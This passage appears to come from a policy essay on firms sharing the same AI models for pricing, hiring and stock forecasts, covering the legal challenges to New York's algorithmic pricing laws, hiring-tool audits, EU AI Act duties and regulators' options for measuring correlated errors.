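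New York amended its antitrust law in October 2025 to stop landlords from setting rents on the recommendations of software that performs a "coordinating function", which roughly means collecting data from several landlords, processing it and recommending rents. Multifamily Dive calls it the first such state ban. RealPage sued, and *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) describes the preliminary ruling that blocked the ban. Judge Valerie Caproni held that software's price recommendations are commercial speech, which has some protection under the US constitution. A law restricting such speech must be a reasonable fit with its goals. She found that RealPage was likely to show this law was not, though she called the decision a "close call".

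Even without the ruling, New York's ban probably would not have covered a landlord who asked a general chatbot about rents. But the ruling could be an obstacle to broader laws. A law against recommending the same price to neighbouring shops, for example, would also restrict recommendations and would probably face the same test.

### What customers learn

New York's price-disclosure law requires a business to tell customers, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* explains that the law applies when the algorithm uses data that can be linked to a particular person or device. A gift shop that charges everyone the same price doesn't have to show the notice, even if a chatbot chose that price for every gift shop in town. If two online shops both show the notice, customers still can't tell whether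 the shops used the same algorithm.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the law as compelled speech and appealed. In February, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the law. In August, the same appeals court struck down a New York City law that required delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), the court objected that the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. A notice about how a shop sets its prices is closer to information about its own services, so that ruling does not necessarily settle the price-disclosure case.

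Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, report that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a similar enforcement policy, under which businesses that fail to disclose their use of personal data to set individual prices could violate consumer protection law. They also report that legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, and that Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut recently restricted the use of shoppers' personal data in pricing.

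Such restrictions can limit one harm from a shared forecast. In the earlier example of two online shops, a shared algorithm made both refuse discounts to the same customers, which they couldn't do without using personal data. But the Maryland and New Jersey laws focus on groceries and exempt certain loyalty discounts and promotional offers, where such a forecast would be most useful.

### What applicants learn

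New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. Employers have to notify candidates at least ten business days before using one. Each year an independent auditor compares the tool's selection rates for different sexes and racial groups, and the employer publishes a summary.

A waiter who gets the same notice from ten cafés doesn't know whether they will screen her résumé with the same tool or different ones. The audit doesn't help her either, because it compares groups and does not follow one person across employers. The city lets auditors pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide a problem in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data, but if the pooled records identified applicants, an auditor could also count how many people were rejected by every employer.

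If the notice named the foundation model, applicants could spread their applications across employers that use different models, which would reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere they apply. They could also polish their résumés with the employer's model, which may rate writing in its own style more highly. Applicants who knew about this would gain at the expense of those who didn't.

The EU AI Act classes software that filters or ranks job applicants as high-risk. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use it, keep its logs and have someone oversee it. The vendor's technical documentation will have to describe any pre-trained model the software is built on. Regulators could use this documentation to identify hiring tools that share a foundation model, which applicants and employers can't easily do. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)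 reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### What regulators learn

Among regulators, those in finance have paid the most attention to firms that depend on the same models. In a 2023 remark quoted by Ballestero and colleagues, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that investors could herd if they got the same signal from one base model. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, raised similar concerns about correlated markets and a small number of AI suppliers in November 2024. In October 2025 it found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and had too little comparable data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms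 using similar models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress.

These bodies have mostly proposed monitoring rather than limits on how many firms may use one model. EU financial firms already have to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which regulators can use to find common dependencies. A similar register for shops would show how many used each model, but not how closely the shops' errors were correlated. In the earlier example with one dominant vendor, the average ρ was 0.53. If the correlation were 0.3 within vendors instead of 0.6, and 0.1 between vendors instead of 0.4, the average would be 0.23, but the register would be the same.

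Knowing which model firms use also isn't enough for a regulator to predict the model's behavior. On the Atlanta Fed panel, Thierry Foucault described an experiment in which algorithms learned to set prices for an asset and typically did not reach the competitive price. The researchers could easily describe the algorithms' behavior but found it very hard to predict, which he said makes it harder to foresee the effects of a new rule.

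### When firms learn that rivals use the same model

Disclosure would reduce correlation only if it gave firms a reason to act differently. When firms set prices, it may instead give them a reason to act alike. Suppose two gift shops sell a candle set that costs them nothing, and each posts a single price of either $30 or $10. As in the coupon example, three quarters of customers would pay $30 and the rest only $10, and when prices differ most people buy from the cheaper shop. If both shops charge $30, each earns $11.25 per customer, and if both charge $10, each earns $5. In either case, a shop that changed its price alone would earn less.

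An owner whose assistant suggests $30 therefore has to guess what the other shop will do. With these figures, $30 is the better choice only if the other shop is more than about 58% likely to also charge $30.

| Chance that the other shop charges $30 | Earnings per customer at $30 | Earnings per customer at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.75 | $7.13 |
| 90% | $10.35 | $8.83 |

An owner who doesn't know where the other shop gets its advice might put the chance at 50% and charge $10. If a public register then shows that the other shop uses the same assistant, she can expect it to have received the same suggestion, so she might raise her estimate to 90% and charge $30. If the other owner reasons the same way, a quarter of the customers can't afford the candles at either shop, although the owners never spoke. The example depends on each owner trusting the other to follow the advice. Disclosure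 would also let shop owners know each other's algorithms, which Jo and colleagues' pricing model assumes they do.

Stock orders would hardly change. A shop that learns that a thousand others use the same forecast doesn't know whether the forecast is too high or too low, so it has no reason to order more or less. The information is valuable to the wholesaler. Suppose real demand typically varies by 5,000 units around 105,000, and one season the shops' orders come in 10,000 above normal. If their errors are independent, nearly all of the increase is probably real. If they share a model and ρ is 0.6, the total is typically off by 7,750 units. When both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the real increase is then

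10,000 × 5,000² / (5,000² + 7,750²) ≈ 2,900 units.

The wholesaler would still fill the shops' orders, but it could raise its own stock by less than 10,000, so smaller swings would reach the factory.

Bakeries that know which model their competitors use might try to choose a different backup mill, but all move to the same second choice. Their assistants might not help either, because when Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy, the models' written reasoning changed considerably but their choices hardly did. Knowing how much flour each mill has left would help the bakeries more than knowing which model their competitors use, just as showing carriers' remaining capacity reduced crowding in the freight simulation.

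Employers might not react to disclosure. In the earlier example of two firms hiring from one pool, each firm got a better hire from the shared algorithm whether or not its rival used it, so learning whether the rival used it would give neither firm a reason to switch.

### What a regulator would need to measure ρ

To measure ρ for stock orders, a regulator would need to know, for each order, which model and version the shop consulted, what the model recommended, what the shop ordered, and what it could have sold. It would also need the same sales and order records from shops that don't use AI, because their errors are correlated too.

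To estimate how much the shops' shared error varies, a regulator would need data from many seasons, not just many shops. Suppose it follows 1,000 shops for ten seasons. In each season, the shops' average error precisely measures the error they share, and the spread around that average measures the errors particular to each shop. But ten seasons provide only ten observations of the shared error. If shared errors follow a bell curve, the estimate of their variance is typically off by √(2/9), or about 47%. Reducing that to 20% would take about 51 seasons. Different trades could supply extra observations, but only if the model's errors about toys, for example, are unrelated to its errors about coats.

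Testing a model on past seasons would save time, provided that those seasons came after its training data ends. Otherwise the training data may include their results. The test would also require the version that shops used at the time, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

Bommasani and colleagues had good access to data in their pymetrics study. Their contract did not let the company edit, restrict or veto their research. They could rescore past applicants reliably because the same game results always produced the same score. With a chatbot, researchers would have to ask each question many times because its answers can vary. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers create new ways for independent researchers to get such data. The Justice Department obtained access to RealPage's code and records only through a lawsuit and a settlement.

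### The burden on small firms

Shop owners often can't name the model behind the assistant in their software, and the vendor may replace that model several times a year. Vendors are therefore better placed to report. A handful of them could tell a regulator which foundation model each product uses, when it changed and how many firms in each trade use the product. This information would be more reliable than forms from a thousand shops that each spent an hour a year on them. Because vendors would be reporting on their own products, the requirement might also survive a free-speech challenge more easily than the delivery-app law did.

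A wholesaler needs to know roughly what share of its customers rely on the same model, but not which customers do. Publishing totals by trade and region would provide this without telling a gift shop which model the shop across the road uses. But in a village with two gift shops, even a total could reveal it.

Existing rules can still place a heavy burden on small firms. Under the EU AI Act, a café owner who ranks applicants with a general chatbot could take on some of a vendor's duties, because she is using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. Local Law 144 doesn't exempt small employers either, although it probably doesn't apply to an owner who reads every résumé and gives the chatbot's ranking little weight.

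Ballestero and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, has said a company's AI governance isn't mature if nobody asks whether its tools help it coordinate with competitors. A large landlord can give that question to its lawyers, but a florist would have to ask the shop across the road which AI tools it uses, which would give both owners the information they need to match prices.
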